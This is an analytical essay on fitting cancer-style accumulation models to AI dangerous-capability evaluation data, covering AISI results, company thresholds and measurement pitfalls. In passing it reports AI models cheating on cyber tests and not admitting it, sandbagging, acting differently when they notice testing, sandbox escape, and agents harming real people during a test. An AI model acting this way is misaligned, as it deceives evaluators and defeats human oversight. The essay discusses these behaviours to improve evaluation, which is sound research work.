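# Inferring the order of dangerous AI capabilities with oncogenetic tree models

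## What the method infers and the assumptions it makes

Oncogenetic trees are statistical models of the order in which tumours gain mutations. Researchers fit them to a table with one row per patient, and each row records only which mutations the patient's tumour carried when a doctor took a sample. The table has no dates and includes each tumour only once. Newer models of the same kind allow more complicated patterns. All of these are accumulation models, or statistical models of how a subject gains events one after another. An event is anything that is either present or absent in a sample, such as a mutation, a symptom or a skill.

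An AI model's gaining a capability could also be treated as an event. AI companies and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, and their results could be put in the same kind of table, with a row for each model and a column for each capability. The table could then be used to study which capabilities tend to come first, and whether any is a strict prerequisite for another, meaning that the second cannot occur without the first. For example, if a model could not copy itself onto a rented server before it could rent one, a model that failed the renting test would give little cause for worry about copying, and the first model to pass would be a warning. But if renting only tends to come first because it is easier, some model may learn to copy itself without being able to rent a server, so a failed renting test would be much less reassuring.

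### Tests, snapshots and profiles

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how capable a model is of causing extreme harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) separates this from the model's propensity to cause such harm, which alignment evaluations measure. The paper also predicts that the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous capabilities, and calls for research into which combinations are worst. This is a reason to study capabilities jointly.

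The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives examples from three fields.

- In biology, a model writes a protocol, meaning step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a procedure with both peaceful and harmful uses. Protocols that score below five out of ten lack something essential. Models first wrote feasible ones in late 2024.
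- In cyber security, a model works through a network of computers that imitates a target and looks for a series of hidden text snippets, which together make up a multi-step attack. Models in the 2025 report had low success rates after the easiest early step. By spring 2026 AISI had seen a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from end to end.
- In self-replication, a model tries such tasks as buying computing power from a cloud provider and copying itself onto it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks. Two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

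The method replaces the patient with a snapshot, one version of an AI model tested once. A snapshot's profile is the set of events present in it. Testers first decide what counts as a pass. If the three events are writing a feasible protocol, buying computing power and succeeding in the attack simulation, a snapshot that does only the first two has a profile of those two events.

Testers already describe some capabilities as prerequisites for others. For example, AISI describes self-replication and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) as capabilities that a model would need to evade human control. Testers arrive at such claims by reasoning about what a task involves. An accumulation model would instead use test results to estimate the order in which capabilities appear, and its estimate could in principle conflict with the experts' judgment.

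### From colon tumours to trees

The idea that cancer develops in steps predates any genetic data on tumours. In the 1950s Nordling, and Armitage and Doll, studied how the incidence of cancer changes with age and concluded that cancer is a multistep process (Beerenwinkel, Greenman and Lagergren, 2016, *Computational Cancer Biology*).

Researchers could study the steps in colon cancer because surgeons can remove colorectal tumours at every stage, from small benign growths (adenomas) to malignant ones (carcinomas). *Genetic alterations during colorectal-tumor development* (1988) reports a search for four genetic alterations in 172 specimens. Mutations in the *ras* genes were present in 9% of adenomas under a centimetre, 58% of larger ones and 47% of carcinomas. A deletion on chromosome 18 rose from 11–13% of early adenomas to 47% of advanced ones and 73% of carcinomas. A deletion on chromosome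 17 was present in 75% of carcinomas but rarely in adenomas. No one had followed a growth from start to finish, so the researchers inferred the order from the stage of each specimen, taking alterations already common in benign growths to be early and those largely confined to carcinomas to be late.

Two years later, *A genetic model for colorectal tumorigenesis* (Fearon and Vogelstein, 1990) turned such findings into the best-known path in cancer genetics. It proposed that a malignant tumour needs mutations in at least four to five genes, and that these often follow a preferred sequence, but that a tumour's behaviour depends more on the total accumulation of changes than on their order. In the 1988 data, more than half of the carcinomas had no *ras* mutation, so that mutation cannot be a prerequisite for carcinoma. The field's founding example is therefore much better evidence that some mutations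 tend to come first than that later steps require them.

Desper and colleagues (1999) introduced the first formal method in *Inferring tree models for oncogenesis from comparative genome hybridization data*. Comparative genome hybridization is a laboratory technique that measures gains and losses of chromosomal regions in tumour cells. Unlike the colon path, an oncogenetic tree can branch and needs no stage labels. Each event has a single parent that must occur before it, but a parent can have several children. The method infers the order from which events occur together.

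### How one sample per patient carries information about order

Cross-sectional data contain one observation of each of many subjects, none of them followed over time. Such data can still contain information about order. *A picture guide to cancer progression and monotonic accumulation models* (Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston, 2024) illustrates this with a chain of three mutations, in which B requires A and C requires B. Three mutations can combine in eight ways, but this chain allows only four profiles: none, A, AB and ABC.

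The following invented figures show how that affects a table of 100 tumours. Mutation A is present in 80 of them, B in 50 and C in 20. The last column gives the number of tumours expected if the three mutations had the same frequencies but occurred independently.

| Profile | Tumours under the chain | Tumours if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 |
| A | 30 | 32 |
| AB | 30 | 32 |
| ABC | 20 | 8 |
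| B | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| AC | 0 | 8 |
| BC | 0 | 2 |

If A, B and C were independent, 20 tumours would have one of the four profiles that the chain rules out, but the table has none. The frequencies alone suggest that A occurs early and C late. The empty rows also show that B has never appeared without A, nor C without B. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston point out that if the samples had included B alone and never A alone, the best-fitting model would make A depend on B.

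The method can infer an order because the tumours have progressed to different points along one path, as Johnston (2026) explains in *Extracting useful information about reversible evolutionary processes from irreversible evolutionary accumulation models*. If all 100 tumours had the profile ABC, each of the six possible orders would fit equally well. A table of AI models that all pass every test would likewise reveal nothing about the order in which they gained those capabilities.

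Never observing one event without another does not prove that the first requires the second. Two unconnected events can show the same pattern when one is much easier to gain than the other. An oncogenetic tree also gives an order of events but no waiting times, because its numbers are the probabilities that an event is present at sampling, given that its parent is.

### The four assumptions

Reading an order from such a table takes four assumptions, which Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston set out for the whole family of models.

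The method assumes that subjects start with no events and gain them one at a time. A tumour with three mutations must therefore have had one and then two, even if nobody sampled it at those stages. Starting with none seems a harmless assumption for AI, since a network has no capabilities before training. But a single training run may raise several capabilities together, because they all draw on the same general skill.

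The models assume that a subject never loses an event once it has gained it. This assumption, called irreversibility, lets a researcher read "absent" as "not yet". It also limits the number of possible histories. Only two routes lead from no events to a given pair, but if events can be lost, Johnston notes, the number of routes is infinite, because a subject can gain, lose and regain the same event. *An Algebraic Approach to Evolutionary Accumulation Models* (2025) says that the assumption may simplify some real processes, but that almost all accumulation models make it. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston cite a 2014 cancer study by Misra and colleagues, who restricted their analysis to small mutations because large chromosomal changes may not obey the assumption. Desper and colleagues had measured these large changes. In AI, safety training or deliberate unlearning can remove or hide a capability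 that an earlier version of the same model showed.

The method assumes that each subject is an independent run of the same process. Patients do not inherit tumours from one another, so the same mutation in two patients counts as two pieces of evidence. Even the early colon data did not fully meet this assumption, because 40 of the 172 specimens came from seven patients. AI models break it more plainly than they break the other three assumptions. Many snapshots descend from the same base model and share its capabilities, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

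Finally, the method assumes that all subjects face the same constraints, so if B depends on A in one tumour, it does in every other. Researchers try to meet this assumption by analysing one type of cancer at a time, but it can still fail. Seven patients in the colon study had an inherited condition that produces many adenomas. None of their adenomas had lost the relevant part of chromosome 5, whereas 29% of other patients' adenomas had. When a table mixes groups with different constraints, a single order may describe none of them. AI models may also face different constraints, because developers train them on different data. AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities while it retains benign ones.

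### Uses outside cancer

None of these assumptions is specific to genes. Diaz-Uriarte and Herrera-Nieto (2022), who built the software package *EvAM-Tools* for fitting such models, say this generality makes the methods widely useful. Researchers have applied accumulation models to drug resistance in HIV and tuberculosis, to the loss of genes from mitochondria, and to subjects further from genetics.

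Johnston, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) inferred the order of symptoms in severe malaria from the hospital records of 2,904 Gambian children, in *Precision identification of high-risk phenotypes and progression pathways in severe malaria*. Refusal to feed and rapid breathing were among the earliest symptoms in the inferred order, and kidney failure and fluid in the lungs were among the latest. Eleven clinicians sorted 25 features into early, intermediate and late, and their average answers correlated moderately with the inferred order, at 0.518. The researchers also fitted the model to half of the patients and used it to predict hidden symptoms in others. Its confident predictions were right 83% of the time, against 68% for a predictor that used only how common each symptom was. Filling in a hidden symptom is easier than forecasting the next one, though, and the researchers could not test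 forecasts because they had data from only one point in time for each child. The same limit would apply to a table of AI snapshots that were each tested once.

The dataset most similar to a capability table is probably the table of animal tool use that Johnston and Røyrvik (2020) analysed in *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence*. Its rows are groups of animals and its columns are 22 ways of using tools. The model assumed that a group never loses a kind of tool use once it has acquired it. It inferred that simple handling of objects, such as throwing and reaching, emerged early, while cutting and the symbolic use of objects emerged late and only in advanced primates. The data have weaknesses that will be familiar to anyone who tests AI models. Some of the animals are close relatives, and observers have not studied all groups with equal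 effort, so an empty cell may mean only that nobody looked hard enough. Johnston and Røyrvik deliberately added errors to the table and found that noise of up to 20% changed the inferred order little.

In a looser parallel from education, Peach, Greenbury and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding learner behaviour in online courses with Bayesian modelling*, fitted a model of the same family to data from 81 management students on the 123 tasks of an online course. They didn't need to infer the order in which each student completed the tasks, because the course website had logged it. Instead, they used the model to distinguish the task sequences of high-scoring students from those of low-scoring students. The study shows that accumulation models can describe learning, but it isn't evidence that they can recover the order of learning from a single observation of each learner.

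### No published application to AI capabilities

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an oncogenetic tree, or any other accumulation model, to the capabilities of AI models. In *A method for comparing inferred evolutionary accumulation dynamics across covariates*, Fernø, Verstraaten and colleagues (2026) list the uses of such models as cancer, drug resistance and other questions in evolutionary biology and disease.

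There is related work on AI. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) raises nearly the same question, how abilities depend on one another and in what order they develop, but leaves it to future studies of the learning process. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model of testing itself, which estimates a lower bound on the dangerous capabilities of frontier systems.

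The nearest results concern the order in which a model learns things during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that the statistics of the training data strongly constrain this order. Its main example is a 2022 study by Chang and Bergen, who found that language models learn words in an order that depends mostly on how often each word occurs in the training text. Researchers get such results by examining a model repeatedly as it learns, so they observe the order directly instead of inferring it. The finding still matters for the inference because a frequent word can come before a rare one in every model without being a prerequisite for it, and the same may be true of capabilities.

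## What release dates already show about the order

Cancer researchers have to infer the order of mutations because a patient's file gives the date of diagnosis, but not when the tumour started to grow or gained each mutation. But AI models have release dates, so if testers note the first model to pass each test, they can often tell in what order capabilities first appeared without an accumulation model.

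### The dates in AISI's results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. In biology, models reached four milestones in about eighteen months. They first beat biologists with doctorates at open-ended questions, and then beat experts at troubleshooting, or giving advice on experiments that have gone wrong. Next they wrote feasible protocols, and finally they beat experts at troubleshooting from images, such as a picture of a petri dish. Going by release dates, the four capabilities appeared in this order, out of 24 possible ones.

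The table lists these results alongside AISI's findings on cyber security and self-replication. The last two rows, on simulated attacks against company networks, draw on AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Date | What a model did for the first time | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Beat experts at open-ended biology questions | Experts scored 38% |
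| Mid-2024 | Beat experts at troubleshooting in writing | Experts scored 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry |
| Late 2024 | Wrote a feasible protocol | Five out of ten on AISI's scale |
| Mid-2025 | Beat experts at troubleshooting from images | Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks |
| 2025 | Completed an expert-level cyber task | Humans typically need over ten years' experience |
| Summer 2025 | Exceeded 60% success on 11 self-replication tasks | Best model of early 2023 scored under 5% |
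| April 2026 | Completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" | 32 steps, about 20 hours for a human expert |
| May 2026 | Completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" | No earlier model had done so |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete either simulation. A later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

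Some of these dates are too coarse to give an order. AISI says only that the first success on an expert-level cyber task came in 2025, so it may have come before or after that summer's image results. Dates also can't separate capabilities that arrive in the same release, and faster progress probably makes such ties more common. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

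Other parts of the order follow from the way testers graded the tasks. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By 2025 the best models succeeded at that level half the time, and that year one completed an expert-level task. Models were always likely to complete the hard tasks last, so this sequence is weak evidence about whether one skill depends on another.

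The record also describes the whole industry rather than any one company's models, because AISI plots the best result so far from any developer and does not name the models.

### The thresholds that companies declare

AI companies add dates of their own. Several have policies that define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level calls for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to advance AI research itself. OpenAI's two levels are High and, above it, Critical. Declarations from 2025 and 2026 include these:

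- In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule it out.
- In July and August 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, and then GPT-5 thinking, as High in biology and chemistry.
- In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons. The company sets this level below the threshold itself.
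- On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). These built on the safeguards of GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from February.
- On 9 July 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated three new models as High in cyber security and in biology and chemistry, but placed all three below High in self-improvement.
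- On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical in cyber security, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains.
- On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.
- On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

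At OpenAI, biology came first, cyber security next and self-improvement last. But this order is based on the dates of decisions about safeguards, and the evidence behind those decisions varies a lot.

OpenAI based GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity on demonstrated abilities. A model gets that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found such flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI "decided to treat" GPT-5 thinking as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

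Anthropic based its November 2026 announcement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this, because the threshold applies if the company either observes a speed-up in AI progress or expects one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just estimated that progress in AI research at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. However, invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic did not let METR publish much of the data behind that estimate. Despite METR's estimate, a researcher who listed the threshold in a table as a capability gained on 10 November would be recording something that Anthropic had not claimed to observe.

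When companies declare a capability as a precaution, it seems to have arrived earlier than it did. If they are more cautious about biology than about cyber security, their declarations will put biology first even if models gained both abilities together. AISI's test results are therefore better evidence of the order than the declarations.

### When the model gained the capability

A model can gain a capability before its release date. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols, so some version existed by early August. A model can also have two release dates. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and released it more broadly later.

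The recorded date can also be too early. AISI dates each result by the release of the original model, even when it tested a later checkpoint, a version of the model saved after more training. If a model came out in March without a certain capability and testers found the capability in a September checkpoint, AISI would date it to March, six months too early. AISI tested later checkpoints of some pre-2025 models and warns that it may therefore underestimate the pace of improvement in places.

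Such differences between versions can be large. AISI had already tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview when it received a newer one, and only the newer one completed Cooling Tower. AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without a new release. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the July versions remained in use in its coding tool, so each name referred to two different models at the same time. A careful record would therefore give each snapshot its own date.

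A model that passes a test must have had the capability by that date. The earliest date the capability could have appeared is harder to determine because it depends on earlier failures, and a failure may only mean that the test did not bring out what the model could do. Suppose one model passes test A in March and another passes test B in June. Capability A probably came first if the best models in March tried test B and failed, but if nobody ran test B until June, either capability could have come first.

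### How the order depends on the testers

Often nobody tested for a capability earlier because no test for it existed. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, the first systematic test of whether AI agents can break out of the sealed environments in which testers run them. Some earlier model may have had this ability, but a record that begins with the test will date it to 2026 at the earliest. Testers can fill such gaps by running new tests on old models, if they still have access to them. AISI introduced its self-replication tasks in spring 2025, but its results go back to a model from early 2023.

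The dates also depend on the pass mark. AISI's first date for biology questions is when a model beat the experts' score of 38%, and a higher mark would have produced a later date.

Testers also limit how much computing power a model may use, usually by capping the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports the effect of raising this limit. About 8% of the institute's shorter cyber tasks were solved only at 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. At a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that would take a human expert about two hours. At 50 million tokens, the figure was about 14 hours.

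A token limit affects the order as well as the dates, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. If a model gains two skills in the same month, one tested by a short task and the other by a long one, a tight limit will let it pass only the short test at first. It will pass the long test later, when a new version needs fewer tokens or the testers raise the limit, so the record will show a gap that the limit created. An order that runs from short tasks to long ones is therefore suspect unless the testers set generous limits throughout.

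Access to models is also uneven. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause.

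Most of these problems shift a date by weeks or months. They matter little for the order of biology questions and image-based troubleshooting, which first appeared more than a year apart, but they could easily reverse the order of two capabilities that appeared in the same quarter.

### Questions that dates cannot answer

Even perfect dates would not show whether one capability requires another. OpenAI treated GPT-5 thinking as High in biology but not in cyber security. It rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Sol at least High in both, and GPT-6.2 Astra at least High in those two fields and in self-improvement. No model on this list reached High in cyber security without also reaching it in biology, and none reached it in self-improvement without the other two. A strict chain, like the one in the invented table of tumours, would produce the same pattern. But it is more likely that OpenAI's models were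 improving at everything and crossed the thresholds at different times, because it is hard to see why a model would need to know how to make biological weapons before it could find flaws in software.

AISI's self-replication tasks raise a similar problem. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there. A model that tried to spread across the internet would have to take these steps in sequence, but models don't necessarily learn steps in the order in which they would carry them out.

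One capability may also make others arrive sooner without being a prerequisite for them. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, describes how AI systems that do AI research could speed up the arrival of capabilities for cyber attacks or biological misuse. Those capabilities could still arrive without automated AI research, but later.

Evidence about prerequisites has to come from models that depart from the usual order. A model that was good at cyber attacks but poor at biology, perhaps because its developer had left the relevant texts out of the training data, would show that cyber attack ability does not require the biology. If there were only three capabilities and the tests never erred, one such model would settle the question without statistics. With twenty capabilities and tests that sometimes err, a few exceptions could be test errors, and a researcher needs an accumulation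 model to judge how many exceptions are too many to explain that way.

The other question is what a lagging developer's next model will gain. Release dates alone can't answer it, because lagging developers don't follow the leaders at a fixed distance, even within cyber security. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the leaders with models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than Opus 4.5.

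Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was also well below the latest leading models at cyber tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. AISI cautions that its own comparison does not predict whether later downloadable models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that it supports no conclusions outside cyber security.

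An accumulation model would instead start from the capabilities the developer's current model has and use the profiles of many other models to estimate which capability usually comes next.

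## Turning evaluation results into a table of capabilities

Programs that fit accumulation models take simple input. *mhn* (Vocht, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes a table with a row for each patient, a column for each mutation, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. AI test results, by contrast, come as percentages, marks out of ten and counts of successful attempts, from several organisations that use different tools. Before fitting a model, a researcher has to choose the rows and columns, decide what score means a capability is present, and decide how to handle missing results. Each of these choices can change the inferred order.

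### Choosing the columns

A column should stand for a capability, not for one test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that researchers often treat the two as the same. But a model may have seen the test questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and a change of wording can shift the score. Psychologists who measure personality with questionnaires have a similar problem, and they deal with it by combining many separate measurements. A capability table could likewise base each cell on several tests.

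AI companies already have lists of capabilities that could serve as columns. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice, companies often test for skills whose scarcity now keeps people from causing severe harm, such as practical laboratory skills. Companies rely on expert judgment to choose these skills, and the Forum warns that experts may pick the wrong ones.

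Columns can also be too narrow. *Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models, describes an analysis of three types of cancer that found stronger evidence of order among signalling pathways, which are groups of genes that work together, than among individual genes. This makes sense if different mutations can disrupt the same pathway, because two tumours can take the same step in different ways. Similarly, one AI model might obtain computing power by passing a provider's identity check and another by finding a provider that doesn't check identity. A single column for obtaining computing power would record both.

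The number of columns has to stay small because the number of possible profiles doubles with each added column, from eight with three columns to 4,096 with twelve. Cancer researchers can use twelve because they have thousands of patients, whereas AISI had studied only a little over 30 AI systems by late 2025.

Overlap between columns is a worse problem, because it can create an order by definition. The cyber levels that AISI bases on human experience may overlap in this way. If the expert tasks require everything an apprentice can do and more, no model can have the expert capability without the apprentice one. A fitted tree would correctly put the apprentice level first, but that order already follows from the definitions.

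AISI's plasmid design tests, in which a model assembles the sequence of a small ring of DNA, overlap in the same way. In the easy version, the model receives the database keys of the pieces it needs and only has to retrieve them. The hard version contains most of the easy one, but the model must first work out which pieces it needs.

Testers can remove some overlap by testing each step separately. In one of its simulated networks, AISI measured how well models found each of the first three hidden text snippets in isolation, so a model that failed at the first could still succeed at the third. If AISI had scored only complete attacks from the beginning, a model could have found the third snippet only after finding the first two. Where testers can't separate two capabilities, the researcher should merge their columns or drop one.

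### Choosing the rows

Each row describes one version of a model, so a product name isn't enough to identify it. For example, the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the later version in six, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports. With a cut-off of five successes, the table would record the capability as absent in the earlier version and present in the later one. Two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, but only the later version completed Cooling Tower, so it was probably better.

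The rows can include models that are not public products, such as Mythos. Anthropic considered it too powerful for general release, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

A row should also specify the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up its work. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, by almost 40% over a basic one. If some snapshots use better scaffolds than others, the table will partly reflect differences between the scaffolds.

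Because safety training makes models refuse some requests, whoever builds the table must also choose which version of each model to use. Some companies keep versions that rarely refuse requests and use them only for testing. Results from these versions show what the model can do, while results from the public version show what an ordinary user can easily get from it. A table that mixes the two will contain differences unrelated to the order in which models gain capabilities.

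### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose a developer tests three generations of a model on two capabilities, X and Y. The generations score 30, 45 and 55 on X, and 10, 40 and 90 on Y. The table shows the profiles that different cut-offs produce.

| Cut-off | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | X | XY | XY | X first |
| 35 | None | XY | XY | Tie |
| 42 | None | X | XY | X first |
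| 50 | None | None | XY | Tie |
| 60 | None | None | Y | Y first |

The order reverses because X starts ahead and Y overtakes it. If X had scored higher in every generation, no shared cut-off could have put Y first. But using the same cut-off for both is rarely justified, since 40% on a hard test may show more skill than 80% on an easy one. With a cut-off of 50 for X and 35 for Y, Y comes first even though it scores lower than X in the first two generations.

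Cancer researchers have a similar problem. A tumour sample mixes many cells, so they must decide how common a mutation has to be before it counts. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston show that a high cut-off can make two mutations that arose one after the other appear together, so the model treats them as a single event. The cut-off of 50 has the same effect on X and Y.

A cut-off should therefore have a justification that doesn't depend on the scores. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies often base cut-offs on the performance of human experts, and also use realistic attack simulations or expert judgment with a safety margin. AISI's pass mark for laboratory protocols has this kind of justification, since it separates feasible protocols from infeasible ones. The researcher should fix the cut-offs before looking at the results, then refit the model with different cut-offs and distrust any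 part of the order that changes.

Chance also affects results near the cut-off. AISI usually makes ten attempts at each task. If five successes count as a pass, a model with a true success rate of 40% will pass 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail 17% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but that isn't possible when a test consists of one long task, such as a simulated attack. It may be better to record a score close to the cut-off as unknown.

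### Why failures are less reliable than passes

A model can fail a test for many reasons besides lacking the capability. The most common is probably weak elicitation, meaning testers did too little to draw out the model's best performance. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, including its instructions and tools, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. AISI says it may generally underestimate what models can do, because it often can't train them further and doesn't always build a scaffold for each one.

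Refusals also hide capabilities. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and its methods recover answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But the expert time needed to get dangerous biological answers rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Safeguards are usually weaker outside biology, so a table based on public versions of models could miss more capabilities in biology than in cyber security, and make biological capabilities seem to emerge later than they do.

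If testers miss one capability more often than another, the table can suggest an order that the snapshots don't support. For example, if ten snapshots have both A and B, but testers miss A in three of them and never miss B, the table will show both capabilities in seven snapshots, only B in three and only A in none. A model fitted to this table will place B before A, although the snapshots provide no evidence about the order.

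Deliberate underperformance could have the same effect if models did it only on tests of dangerous capabilities. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted cases and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI cautions that its monitoring may miss some cases. For now, there is less evidence for deliberate underperformance as a cause of failure than for poor tools or refusals.

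Evaluations can also produce false positives, in which a model passes a test without having the capability. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may remember the answers. Models may also cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. *The Temporal Order of Genetic and Pathway Alterations in Tumorigenesis* gives an example of a false positive in cancer data, a mutation that a laboratory detects but that has no function.

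False positives are easier to find than missed capabilities. Testers can keep their questions private, and they can read the record of a successful attempt to see how the model did it. The record of a failed attempt can't show what the model would have done with better tools. "Absent" is therefore usually weaker evidence than "present", and a model fitted to the table should allow a higher rate of missed capabilities than of false positives.

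### Missing and conflicting results

Many cells will have no result because no one ran that test on that snapshot. If a program accepts only 1 and 0, the researcher has to drop the row or guess the missing value. *Flexible inference of evolutionary accumulation dynamics using uncertain observational data* (Renz, Brun and Johnston, 2025) introduces HyperLAU, a program that accepts a question mark in those cells.

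HyperLAU uses every profile that is compatible with the known cells. If a snapshot has the first of three capabilities, lacks the third and has an unknown result for the second, two profiles are possible. The program adds the probabilities of observing them and searches for the model that makes the whole table most likely. Each further unknown cell in a snapshot doubles the number of compatible profiles, which slows the calculation.

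Renz and colleagues tested HyperLAU on 295 samples of tuberculosis bacteria with known resistance or susceptibility to ten drugs. When they replaced each entry with a question mark with 50% probability, HyperLAU still recovered the main early steps. But it clearly put resistance to isoniazid before resistance to rifamycin, while the complete data had left that order uncertain, so losing half of the data made this step look more certain than it was.

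Dropping incomplete rows can be worse, because it can remove evidence about the order. Earlier studies had used only the complete samples from a dataset of 1,000 bacterial samples. This excluded many of the bacteria that resisted streptomycin but not rifamycin, because they had at least one missing result. When Renz and colleagues included them in an analysis with HyperLAU, they found a high probability that resistance to streptomycin came before resistance to rifamycin.

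The program can also handle conflicting results if they are entered as unknown. Renz and colleagues did this with a dataset on the loss of functions in mitochondria, where the literature had conflicting reports for 26 of 81 organisms. The same approach would be reasonable if two institutes got different results for the same AI snapshot. But failures are less reliable than passes, so a pass that testers have checked for cheating and contamination should usually outweigh another institute's failure.

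HyperLAU's main weakness for this purpose is that it in effect treats an unknown cell as equally likely to be present or absent. The tuberculosis data had few results for the drug prothionamide, and the program gave a high but uncertain probability that resistance to it came first. In AI, blanks are probably most common among weaker models, because companies often do little more than compare these with earlier models on standard tests. Weaker models would lack most of the untested capabilities, so treating presence and absence as equally likely would make difficult capabilities look too common among these models and place them too early in the order. But if the researcher marks the capabilities absent because the models are weak, the table will reflect the order the researcher assumed. The best remedy is to run the missing tests on at least some of the weaker models.

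### How the choice of models biases the order

Even a complete table can mislead if it contains the wrong mix of models. Testers concentrate on the most advanced models, which have already gained the easier capabilities. AISI reported in 2025 that every frontier model it tested could beat experts at written troubleshooting of experiments. In a table of only those models, every entry in the column for this capability would be "present", so the column would give no information about order.

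Older models can supply the missing early profiles, and so can downloadable models, which lag behind the leading models. But AISI estimates that this lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk to four to seven. If it keeps shrinking, new downloadable models will provide fewer early profiles.

Companies use some models internally before releasing them, so a table of released models will also tend to leave out the most advanced profiles, which are the most relevant to what comes next. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

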